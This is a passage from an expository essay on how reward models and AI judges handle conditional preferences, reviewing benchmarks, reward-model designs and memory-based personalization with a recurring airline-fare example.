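A more detailed context makes the replies easier to judge but is harder to infer. In the extreme case, the context could be "The preferred response is [y]". Judging the replies would then be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as writing the best reply.

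### Pairs of replies that swap places

A model can score well on an ordinary test without using the context. Preference Bench is a set of comparisons that come with criteria, but the better reply is usually better by any standard. The open judge model Prometheus-2 scored 95.0% without the criteria and 95.1% with them.

Pitis and colleagues avoided this by giving every pair of replies two contexts that reverse the preference. In one example, a user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply covers vitamin C and the topping's invention in Canada in the 1960s, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The first is better if the criterion is to include nutritional facts and historical data, and the second if it is to consider the economic impact on the food industry. A model that ignores the criterion picks the same reply both times, so it is right once per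 pair and scores 50% overall, however well it judges quality in general.

The dataset also expresses each context as a scenario. In one, a student needs the essay for a nutrition class, and in the other, for a national business studies competition. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the contexts and the replies. The training set has about 10,000 pairs and the test set about 1,000, and the two sets share no requests.

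The table shows how often each model chose the reply that the dataset labels as better. Mistral RM is a reward model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Pitis and colleagues trained it further on about 34,000 examples, most of them from their own training pairs.

| Judge | No context | One-sentence criterion | Described scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
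| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral RM, before further training | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Mistral RM, after further training | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, on 100 examples of each kind | not tested | 97.0% | 95.0% |

Models that had not been trained on this kind of data mostly followed a one-sentence criterion. They did worse with scenarios, from which they had to infer the criterion. For every pair, one of the two contexts contradicts the model's default choice. Even if all of GPT-4 Turbo's errors with one-sentence criteria occurred in those contexts, it was right in about 80% of them. The same calculation for scenarios gives only about 50%.

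The further training nearly closed the gap between criteria and scenarios. Some of this gain may be specific to GPT-4 Turbo's style of writing contexts, since the training and test data came from the same process. But the trained model's score also rose from 67.9% to 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench, another group's set of comparisons, where the context is a set of instructions to the chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.0%. So part of the skill carried over, though much less than one would expect from the 98.5% figure.

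### Criteria that models ignored

Pitis and colleagues then used two criteria that should override a model's usual taste. The "nonsense" criterion says that the reply should make no sense and that the rating should be random, so a model that follows it should agree with the original labels about half the time. The "negative" criterion says, "We are seeking bad examples", and tells the model to rate poor replies higher. Agreement should then fall well below 50%. These are the results on Preference Bench:

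| Model | No context | Nonsense criterion | Negative criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.3% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, without instruction training | 80.0% | 67.8% | 80.1% |
| Prometheus-2 | 95.0% | 87.6% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4% | 49.3% | 30.9% |
| Mistral RM, after further training | 91.3% | 54.2% | 29.3% |

Llama 3 8B Instruct made almost the same choices when told to prefer bad replies as when told nothing, although it had followed 85% of the pizza-style criteria. The further training also helped Mistral RM follow the instruction to prefer bad replies, but not in every case. Under that instruction, its agreement with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, fell only from 77.2% to 51.8%. Fully reversing its choices would have lowered agreement to 22.8%.

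These criteria are odd, and a developer might even want a reward model not to follow a request for bad replies. The nonsense criterion also supports conflicting preferences, because a model could follow its first half by preferring the less sensible reply. Llama 3 70B Instruct may have done that, since its agreement fell to 28.9%. But such a conflict can't explain Llama 3 8B Instruct's poor result on the negative criterion, which clearly states what to prefer.

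### When a condition contradicts the default

A model can take a condition into account and still make the wrong choice. Suppose a reward model scores the nutrition reply 1 point higher for reasons unrelated to the criterion, perhaps because it is better written. The nutrition criterion raises this lead to 1.6 points, and the economics criterion lowers it to 0.4. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of choosing the nutrition reply is then 83% under the nutrition criterion and 60% under the economics criterion, where it should be below 50%.

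Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, similarly divide a reward into a "prompt-free" part, which depends only on the reply, and a "prompt-related" part, which also depends on what the user wrote. They argue that ordinary training gives a model too little reason to learn the second part. Training widens the gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected replies, and they point out that a model can widen it just by telling the two replies apart. If people chose the better-written reply in most training pairs, the model can lower its loss by scoring good writing higher, whatever the user asked for. This default may then outweigh the condition in a new case.

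Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, measured how much a model's default preference affects whether it follows a stated criterion. Their test has 3,725 comparisons of text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria, such as whether a poem's first stanza vividly describes the cats in a picture, and judged which output met each one better. The researchers first had each model choose without a criterion, then compared its accuracy on criteria that agreed with that choice and criteria that contradicted it. Accuracy was lower on the contradicting criteria, by 26.3% on average for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

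Some of this drop may occur because a model can't tell two videos apart. It will then tend to be wrong both with and without the criterion, and the comparison will be counted as one where the criterion contradicted its default. The reversed pairs of Pitis and colleagues are a cleaner design because the same two replies appear under both criteria. But people wrote the criteria in *Omni-Reward*, so its results don't depend on how an AI model writes criteria.

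Jin and colleagues also trained a model with and without stated preferences in the data. On the text comparisons, excluding ties, the original model scored 74.0%. It scored 62.3% after training on general comparisons alone, and 85.8% when the training data also included 69,000 comparisons with a stated preference. The fall to 62.3% suggests that ordinary preference training can weaken a model's ability to follow a criterion. However, part of the fall could be because the original model wrote out its judgements while the trained versions gave scores. That difference can't explain the gap of more than 23 points between the two trained versions, though the better one also had more data.

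### Finding the condition that matters

People rarely give a system only the relevant criterion. An assistant may have a lot of information about a user, most of it irrelevant to the current request.

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested this with 288 invented users. They took the users' values from answers to the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion and national pride, and gave each user four style preferences, such as warm or cold and wordy or concise. GPT-4o wrote replies to 24 prompts, such as a question about whether family is important. Six models then chose between the two replies in each pair on behalf of each user.

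The test included only conversations where GPT-4.1 made every choice correctly when given only the relevant values and style preferences, so the replies contained enough information for a perfect score. But when the six models received the full profile, with about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best result was 75%. GPT-4.1 wasn't one of the six, so weaker judgement may explain part of the gap, but the amount of irrelevant information probably matters too. When choices depended on the user's values, GPT-4.1-mini was 5 to 6 points more accurate if it wrote out its reasoning before choosing. In one case, it then picked out the statement that God was not important in the user's life and rejected a religious reply it had previously chosen.

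Without a profile, the models leaned towards secular values, and most preferred wordy replies. When one reply matched a user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, with no indication of which mattered more, all six models favoured style, by an average of 33 percentage points. They still did so when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements about values and four about style, so they weren't favouring style just because those preferences were easier to find. The users hadn't said that values mattered more, so this isn't strictly an error. But it shows that including both preferences in a profile doesn't specify how a model should weigh them.

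A model may also have to infer the profile itself. Pitis and colleagues created five users, had GPT-4 Turbo label the test pairs as each user would, and gave GPT-4 Turbo a few of each user's choices from which to write a description. Their trained model then judged the replies using that description:

| What the model received | Average agreement with the user's labels |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 52.8% |
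| A description inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| A description inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| A description inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The user's actual profile | 80.3% |

For one user, whose tastes conflicted with the model's defaults, agreement rose from 31% to 76% with 32 choices. A modest number of choices can reveal much about a user's preferences, at least when one description explains them all.

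Guessing the context of a single request was much less useful. On the Chatbot Arena votes, a context that GPT-4 guessed from the request and the two replies raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also given the person's choice, its context raised accuracy to 90.9%. This fits the idea that the difficulty lies in inferring the context, not applying it. But a context written with knowledge of the choice may simply reveal it, as "The preferred response is [y]" would in the extreme case.

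### Inferring a preference from the request

A user's wording is often the best clue to the kind of answer they want. A request for "a precise legal definition" of armed robbery suggests a short, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop suggests a casual one. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a test of 1,097 items based on examples like this. Each item has four replies that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each reply, a language model wrote a request that only that reply suits, and two paraphrases of that request.

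A model that ignored the request would rank the four replies the same way every time, so it would judge half of the pairwise comparisons correctly and put the right reply first a quarter of the time. The best of 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, judged 70.0% of the comparisons correctly and put the right reply first 49.2% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, did about as well when it ranked all four replies at once (69.8% and 49.3%).

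The models also reacted to wording that shouldn't matter. Skywork's model gave the same ranking for all three versions of a request 58% of the time, while Qwen3-235B did so only 16% of the time. A model that ignored the request would score 100%, so high consistency isn't good in itself, but Qwen3-235B's low score means its choices often depended on the phrasing as well as the preference behind it. Language models wrote these requests and did most of the checking, and Zhou and Li inspected a random fifth of the items by hand. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from requests that don't clearly favour one reply.

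### Using the prompt without changing the choice

The wording of a prompt can't supply a condition if the reward model barely uses the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested how much reward models use the question when they score worked solutions to problems. Cutting down the question had little effect on the scores or rankings of the solutions, as long as the solutions were well organised. Shuffling the question or changing its numbers had a large effect. The models seem to have responded to contradictions between the question and the solution, but not to missing parts of the question.

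Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that reward models gave replies much lower scores when they were paired with the wrong prompt. They took replies from a set of rated conversations and rescored each one as an answer to four other prompts, chosen at random. For six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average score fell by between 1.1 and 3.7 standard deviations. The original prompt gave the highest of the five scores for 88% to 99% of replies, compared with 20% by chance. Scores also fell, though usually by less, with related prompts that asked for something else. These models' scores clearly depend on whether a reply belongs to its prompt.

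A reward model may score a reply lower under the wrong prompt without following a condition, because the wrong prompt may lower the scores of different replies equally. Suppose two replies score 4 and 3 under their own prompt, and 1 and 0 under another. Both lose three points, so the first still scores one point higher. Bradley-Terry training depends only on the gap between two scores, so it doesn't determine how many points a prompt adds to or takes from both replies. A conditional preference requires the prompt to affect the two replies differently, by enough to reverse their order.

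The shared part of the score still matters when developers select the best replies from many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the top-scoring 30% of a pool of replies, then selected again after subtracting an average score for each prompt. This did not change the ranking of replies within each prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, the drop was 0.07 to 0.33 points for the six reward models, and 0.10 and 0.22 points for the judges Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, respectively. The shared part evidently helped identify which prompts had received good replies.

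A high score therefore means different things on different tests:

| What the model receives | What it must do | Score if it ignored this | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-sentence criterion | Apply the criterion | 50% | 98.5% with training on similar data, 92.5% without |
| A described scenario | Work out a criterion and apply it | 50% | 96.2% with training on similar data, 81.1% without |
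| A profile with about 200 statements | Find the relevant ones and apply them | about 50% | 75% |
| A request that suits one style | Infer the style and recognise it | 50% | 70.0% |
| A reply with its own prompt and four others | Notice which prompt the reply answers | 20% | 99% |

The models and the replies differ from test to test, so the scores don't measure exactly how much harder one task is than another. But in the two rows where the replies are the same, the models without special training did worse when they had to infer the criterion. A booking assistant that hears "I like JetBlue" also has to infer the criterion, and from less information than a paragraph about the traveller's situation would give it.

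### Conditions and labels written by AI

Most of these tests use language models to write the conditions, the replies or the labels. This lets researchers vary one thing at a time, but it can make the task too easy. In the pizza example, the second criterion includes the phrase "economic impact" and the second reply includes "economic perspective", so a model could match the words without understanding the criterion. Matching words would not help with "JetBlue if it costs at most $30 more" when JetBlue costs $224 and the other fare is $187. The model has to work out that the difference is $37, so the condition fails. The tests above mostly concern the content and style of replies, so even a score of 98.5% is little evidence of how well a model follows a numerical condition like this one.

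Filtering can also make a test easier. Ghate and colleagues kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly, which removed any that were too subtle for it. They describe their controlled setup as an upper bound on what models would manage in practice. Human checks provide some reassurance about the labels. People agreed with at least 95% of the labels they checked for Pitis and colleagues, and Ghate and colleagues report that human checkers judged 98.6% of the data valid. But these checks don't show whether real users have preferences like the invented ones.

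An AI judge may also be inconsistent about what a condition implies. When GPT-4 Turbo scored replies one at a time for the five invented users, it agreed with its own earlier labels only 73.8% of the time. The much smaller trained model agreed with those labels more often. As a precaution, researchers often tell a judge to set aside its own preferences. The prompt in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, includes this instruction and tells the judge to use only the given criterion. The results with the negative criterion are a reason to check whether a judge follows such an instruction.

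Those tastes can depend on context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five language models choose between countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models answered either with no particular task or while preparing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The researchers compared every pair of these framings for each model and question, and the choices changed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its choices about life expectancy in six of ten comparisons, although that question has a factual answer. Rewording the instructions had a much smaller effect than changing the task.

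In a second experiment, the models chose between outcomes such as saving lives in different regions. Trhlik and colleagues used the choices to calculate how many lives in one region a model treated as equal to one life in another. Such exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47 when the framing changed.

This is only indirect evidence about AI-written labels, because choosing between countries differs from judging chatbot replies. If judging works the same way, though, a developer's description of the task to an AI judge becomes another hidden context, and a reward model trained on the labels will learn preferences that hold only under that description. Developers could check for this by having the judge label the same pairs under several task descriptions, keeping the stated criterion the same, and looking for labels that change.

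## Ways of building conditions into a learned reward

In the tests above, someone stated a condition and the model had to apply it, as the reward model of Pitis and colleagues learned to do. Developers can also design a reward model that stores conditions itself. Suppose again that our traveller will pay up to $30 extra for JetBlue on a short flight and up to $80 extra on a long one. The condition could go in any of these places:

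| Place | What the system stores |
|---|---|
| Features | "JetBlue" counts as 0.375 on a short flight and 1 on a long one, and its weight is always $80 |
| Weights | The weight on JetBlue is $30 when the request is for a short flight and $80 when it is for a long one |
| A written specification | A sentence giving both limits, which a judge model or a program checks |
| Examples | Past bookings on short and long flights, which the model reads before each new choice |

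For this traveller, the features and the weights give the same scores, because 0.375 × $80 = $30. But the designs differ in what developers have to ask people and which conditions each design can express.

### Conditions in the features

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, describe a robot working in a kitchen. Its distance from the stove matters when the stove is hot and makes no difference when the stove is off. They argue that the person values safety over speed in both cases, and that only the importance of the distance changes. Their reward model therefore keeps the person's weights θ fixed and puts the context into "calibrated features":

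R(s) = Σ θᵢ φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

Here, s describes the whole scene, φᵢ(s) is an ordinary feature such as the distance from the stove, and φ′ᵢ is a small neural network that adjusts the feature's value based on the scene. When the stove is off, φ′ᵢ should give every distance the same value, so that distance can't affect the reward.

To train φ′, the robot asks about one feature at a time, such as keeping away from the stove. It shows a person two scenes and asks in which one the robot better respects that feature. The person can also answer that the scenes are equal, which should be the answer whenever the stove is off in both. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula with φ′ as the score. Ordinary comparisons, in which the person says which scene they prefer overall, then determine the weights.

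Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with simulated users and a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. They used as a baseline a network that had to learn the effects of context from ordinary comparisons. Calibrated features matched its accuracy with a tenth of the preference queries, and were up to 15% more accurate when only five to ten queries were available. The advantage was smaller when all three features in a task depended on context.

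The tenfold saving does not count the 100 or 300 queries each method had already used to learn its features. If one method then needs 10 more queries and the other needs 100, the totals are at least 110 and 200, less than a twofold difference. The saving is large only if the robot reuses the same calibrated features for many tasks.

A robot may not be able to reuse calibrated features for many people. In one study, 12 participants each answered 100 queries about each of two features, then rated versions trained on 25, 50 or all 100 of the answers. They rated every calibrated version above the original feature, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 queries. But while six participants had broadly similar preferences about how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, the other six described five variations.

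In the simulations, the networks also did not fully learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off, even though this example motivated the method. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of scenes, which can miss important cases. They did not see the same failure in the human study, where the context took only a few values.

A more basic objection is that some conditions reverse a preference, as the time of day does for our passenger's choice of seat, and changing only a feature's importance can't do that. The formula itself could represent a reversal, since φ′ could score the window 1 and the aisle 0 overnight, and the other way round by day. But if asked which of two flights better respects "window seat", the passenger would presumably pick the one with the window seat at any hour, so the answers wouldn't reveal the reversal. The developer would have to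 ask about "a suitable seat" instead, and so would already need to suspect that the preference reverses. The simulations don't test this case, because in all seven rules that the simulated users followed, context changed how much a feature mattered but never which direction was better.

### Conditions in the weights

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model, ArmoRM, that scores a chatbot's reply on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and safety. A second network, the gate, reads the user's prompt x and decides how much each objective counts for a reply y:

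R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) rᵢ(x, y), where every gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 and they add up to 1

ArmoRM scores replies on several objectives and uses a gate to weight them according to the prompt. Safety can count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with maths. The model learns the objectives from detailed ratings of replies and the gate from ordinary comparisons. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, then a new test of reward models, while the Bradley-Terry model it was built on scored 83.6. The gate can't explain the whole difference, because the Bradley-Terry model had not learned from the detailed ratings.

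For the traveller, a gate could give the airline more weight relative to price when the request is for a long flight. But the gate's only input is the prompt, so it could not apply the condition "only when the fares are close" if the fares appear only in the options. It also can't make a weight negative, so to reverse the passenger's seat preference, the model would need separate objectives for window and aisle seats that the gate could shift weight between.

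The ban on negative weights also caused a problem with length. Most of the objectives gave higher scores to wordy replies, and a sum with positive weights would inherit this bias. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a fixed multiple of the wordiness score from each objective, chosen so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with wordiness across a reference dataset. This correction is unconditional, because it is the same whether or not a prompt needs a long answer.

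Detailed ratings are expensive, so Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, learn the separate rewards from ordinary comparisons. They assume that each judgement comes from one of several hidden groups:

p(a over b, given x) = Σ wₖ(x) / (1 + exp(rₖ(b) − rₖ(a)))

Each rₖ is a complete reward model, and wₖ(x) is the chance that it applies to prompt x. One reward can favour window seats and another aisle seats, so the model can represent preferences that reverse between contexts. But the comparisons don't show which reward belongs to which context, so the weights need a second round of training on 50 examples per criterion, each with the context written out.

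Shen and colleagues' model chose correctly on 82.2% of comparisons from the dataset of Pitis and colleagues, while a single reward model did so on 65.9%. Much of that gap seems to come from the training data, a small set of comparisons that often contradict each other. When Shen and colleagues trained both models on a much larger general dataset, the single reward model scored 80.0% on the same test and theirs scored 81.1%. They also point out that their method needs the context stated in words, while real users often reveal what they want only indirectly, through a conversation or their behaviour.

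A model can also choose its weights after looking at the options. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people compare two options only on the features where they differ most:

p(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wₖ(Uᵢₖ − Uⱼₖ))), summed over those features only

Here Uᵢₖ is the value of feature k for option i, and the weights wₖ never change. Suppose people use only the feature on which the options differ most, JetBlue scores 1 and Delta 0, and fares are measured in units of $30. A $20 fare gap is 0.67 units, less than the difference of 1 between the airlines, so they choose by airline. A $150 gap is 5 units, so they choose by fare. This is almost exactly "JetBlue when the fares are close", and like the threshold rule it can produce cycles. However, the model learns only the weights, so the developer has to supply the rule for selecting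 features, and in this example the traveller's condition is implicit in the choice to measure fares in units of $30.

### Conditions in writing

Several groups now score replies against a rubric, a list of what a good reply to each prompt must do. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write a rubric with weighted criteria for each prompt. Another model wrote short programs to check exact requirements, such as a word limit. Both models worked from the prompt alone, before there were any replies, so every reply to a prompt is judged by the same standard.

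A judge model then marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and separately gives the reply an overall mark. If the prompt has exact requirements, the reward is

R = (rubric score + share of checks passed + α × overall mark) / (2 + α)

All three scores run from 0 to 1, and α sets the weight of the overall mark. The method needs no human comparisons. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the rubric alone scored 77.0 and the overall mark alone scored 80.0. Together they scored 84.7, and adding the programs raised this to 85.1. Training four chatbots on the full reward raised their average scores on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points.

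Writing suits conditions well. A sentence can say "window overnight, aisle by day" as easily as it can give a dollar limit, and the traveller can read it and correct it. A program could also subtract one fare from the other exactly, where a judge model might only match words. (The programs in this study checked simpler things, such as length, counts and required phrases.)

The reward formula weakens the conditions, though, because it averages them with everything else. If α is 1, a booking that breaks the traveller's fare limit but is otherwise perfect scores (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. A booking that respects the limit, with a rubric score of 0.5 and an overall mark of 0.4, scores (0.5 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.63. The system would therefore rank the booking that breaks the limit higher. If the traveller means the limit strictly, it should rule out options before any averaging.

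The model that writes the rubric is also given only the prompt, so even a very capable one can't account for a $30 limit that the traveller hasn't mentioned. The choice of this model made little difference on RewardBench 2, where the full reward's score fell from 85.1 to 84.5 when Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with an open-weight model.

### Conditions in examples

Language models can pick up a task from examples in their input without any further training, an ability known as in-context learning. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use it to predict the choices of people whom the model has never met. The model reads M of a new person's past choices along with a new pair of options. In the simplified version that they analyse, the predicted gap between the scores of the two new options is

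gap = (1/M) × Σ zⱼ (dⱼ · Ud)

The list d contains the differences between the new options' features, and dⱼ contains the same differences for past pair j. zⱼ is +1 or −1 depending on which option the person chose, and U is a matrix that the model learned from other people's choices. In effect, each past choice counts in favor of whichever new option resembles the one the person chose. The logistic formula then turns the gap into a probability.

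Sun and colleagues prove that this method goes wrong for some people even with unlimited examples. For example, suppose every past pair was JetBlue against Delta at the same fare. One traveller scores JetBlue 1 point higher than Delta and chooses it 73% of the time. Another scores it 3 points higher and chooses it 95% of the time. The average of z is 0.46 for the first traveller and 0.91 for the second, so it only about doubles when the true gap triples. A model that multiplies the average by 2.16 gets the first traveller right, but gives the second a gap of 1.96 points and predicts that they choose JetBlue 88% of the time instead of 95%.

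Their proof doesn't support their broad conclusion that adapting to new people from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures". The choices contain the information, because running the logistic formula in reverse turns 95% back into 3 points. The problem is using one fixed multiplier for everyone. Bower and Balzano prove that, in their model, unlimited choices determine the weights whenever the pairs differ in enough ways to separate the features. Their result covers the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with features as a special case.

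The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to choose. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard psychological model, evidence accumulates with random noise until it reaches a threshold, and with time in suitable units this gives

gap = ½ × average of z / average response time

The two travellers would take 0.231 and 0.151 units of time on average. With these times, the formula gives the correct gaps of 1 and 3 without needing a fixed multiplier to correct for a nonlinear relationship.

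In the experiments, response times raised accuracy for simulated people unlike those in the training data from 78% to 89% with the simplified model, and from 69% to 88% with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The researchers also used data from 42 real people who had chosen between risky pairs of foods. For people held out of training, response times raised accuracy from 63% to 71% when the model saw 16 examples, but only from 58% to 61% when it saw four. A booking site would have more trouble measuring response times, because a traveller who spends ten minutes on a page may be on the phone instead of deciding.

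This model uses examples to infer who the person is and assigns that person one fixed set of weights. It won't learn when a preference applies unless a feature already expresses the condition. If the traveller's short and long trips are mixed, it will estimate a value for JetBlue somewhere between $30 and $80. Adding a feature for "JetBlue on a long flight" would fix this. So would giving the model only past trips like the current one, but then someone has to decide which trips are alike.

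A general language model might sort the examples by itself, but small ones have done badly at this. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) put 50 to 64 of a simulated user's choices in the prompt of two models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, then asked what the user would choose next. The models were right 38% to 46% of the time with three options, where guessing would score 33%, and 27% to 38% of the time with four, where guessing would score 25%. Larger models should do better.

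### Conditions that aren't there

A model that can represent many conditions can also find conditions that don't exist. Suppose a traveller takes 25 trips at similar fares, 20 on JetBlue and five on Delta, and that the Delta trips have nothing in common. The record also contains ten yes-or-no facts about each trip, such as whether it left before noon, and each is as likely to be true as false. The chance that all five Delta trips agree on a particular fact is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. The chance that they agree on at least one of the ten is

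1 − (15/16)¹⁰ = 48%

With 40 facts, the figure is 92%. A flexible model would then have a false rule that fits every Delta booking, perhaps that the traveller flies Delta only before noon.

Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, measure this kind of flexibility for CP-nets by the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every possible pattern of answers, even a random one, fits some net. With ten yes-or-no features and no limit on how many others the preference over each feature can depend on, that size is 1,023. If each preference can depend on at most one other feature, it is at least 19 and at most about 50, because there are too few such nets to fit every pattern of answers to a larger set.

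Thonet and colleagues show the cost in practice. They compared a reward model that retrains an entire language model for each user with one that learns only 20 numbers. For the simpler model, GPT-4o proposed 20 features, such as how humorous a reply is. A small language model scored every reply on each feature, and training found one weight per feature for each user. One test used 10 fantasy characters choosing what to do in a game, and the other used eight imaginary users choosing between explanations. With the same small language model underneath, the accuracies were:

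| Test | Choices | Entire model retrained | 20 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 64 used in training | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| Game | new | 63.9% | 69.4% |
| Explanations | 50 used in training | 99.6% | 80.6% |
| Explanations | new | 72.0% | 75.3% |

The retrained model reproduced nearly all the choices it had seen but did worse on new ones, so its near-perfect fit didn't mean it had understood the user. With a different underlying language model, the two approaches did almost equally well on new choices, so the simpler one isn't always better. GPT-4o made all the choices on the users' behalf, and the users in the explanations test had simple, stable tastes, which suits a model with fixed weights.

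Real conditions are hard to confirm from a few choices. Suppose each of N trips gives a noisy measurement of how much extra the traveller would pay for JetBlue, and half the trips are long. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average over all trips has a standard error of σ/√N. The difference between the long-trip average and the short-trip average has a standard error of

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

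The standard error of the difference is twice that of the average. If the difference is also half the size of the average, as it would be for a traveller who pays $30 extra on short flights and $50 on long ones, it is four times as hard to distinguish from noise. Confirming it then takes 4², or 16, times as much data as confirming the average, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

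With less data, the results are misleading as well as uncertain. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, it has only a 10% chance of detecting the difference. When it does detect the difference, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size. The learner would seldom detect the traveller's $20 difference, and when it did, its estimate would average nearly $70.

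A condition that switches a preference on and off is much easier to learn than one that only weakens it. If JetBlue is worth $80 extra on long flights and nothing on short ones, the $80 difference is twice the average premium of $40, so confirming the difference takes no more data than confirming the average.

The multiple of 16 doesn't generally apply to methods that pull uncertain estimates towards a default. Gelman advises accepting the uncertainty instead of waiting for statistical significance. For our traveller, a cautious learner could start by valuing JetBlue at the average of $55 on every flight, then let the values for short and long flights move apart as bookings accumulate. Until then, it might pay $50 extra for JetBlue on a short flight, where the traveller would have paid only $30.

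By the same calculation, confirming the gap between $30 and $80 takes about five times as many trips as confirming the $55 average. If 20 trips are enough for the average, establishing the condition would take almost a decade of bookings from someone who flies ten times a year. It would be quicker to ask them whether they would pay more for JetBlue on a long flight.

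## Whether assistants know when a remembered preference applies

If the traveller tells an assistant how much extra they would pay for JetBlue, the assistant still has to remember the answer and apply it months later. Many chatbots now keep a memory between conversations. A model notes facts about the user in short sentences, and the system adds them to later prompts. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual input as the system's instructions, then a list of all the memories, whether or not they are relevant, then the user's request.

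The model can easily leave out a condition when it writes the memory. Suppose the traveller says "I like JetBlue" while looking at fares of $220 and $200. If the model saves only "User likes JetBlue", the assistant loses the fares that the preference depended on. A language model that receives today's fares could still work out when the preference doesn't apply.

Some developers rank memories below other instructions. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice assistant in which the user's current request overrides stored preferences. This helps if the traveller asks for Delta, but not if they ask for "a flight to Boston" on a day when JetBlue costs $150 more, because that request doesn't conflict with the memory. The assistant can also build a profile of the user, which it updates only after several sessions support the change. But several JetBlue bookings made when airlines' fares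 were similar would support "likes JetBlue" without revealing the limits of that preference.

### The same preference in two situations

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a remembered preference applies. Its benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations, and only the situation changes within a pair, not the preference or the request. In one pair, the user likes food so hot that it numbs the mouth, and asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user is choosing their own dinner. In the second, they are sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. The user still likes hot food, but the preference should guide the answer only in the first situation.

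Each model received 16 memories, including the relevant one, and handled the two situations in separate calls. In one version of the test, it chose from four replies, which were the same in both situations:

- one that follows the preference;
- one that departs from it and acknowledges doing so;
- one that departs from it without comment;
- one that answers an unrelated request.

A model succeeded on a pair if it followed the preference in the first situation and picked either of the two replies that departed from it in the second. Choosing at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. In the other version, the model wrote its own answers and succeeded if both suited their situations.

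| Model | Succeeded when choosing replies | Succeeded when writing answers | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
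| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable, because the scoring rules differ and a list of replies makes the option of setting the preference aside explicit. But the gap also appears within the same pairs. When a model had chosen the correct reply in both situations, it still used the preference in both of the answers it wrote itself 72% to 92% of the time.

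The scores for choosing replies may also overstate the models' ability. When Lu and colleagues reran five of the models without the memories, the models still picked the preference-following reply 30% to 40% of the time where it fitted and only 2% to 3% of the time where it didn't. The situations and replies therefore reveal part of the answer even without any information about the user.

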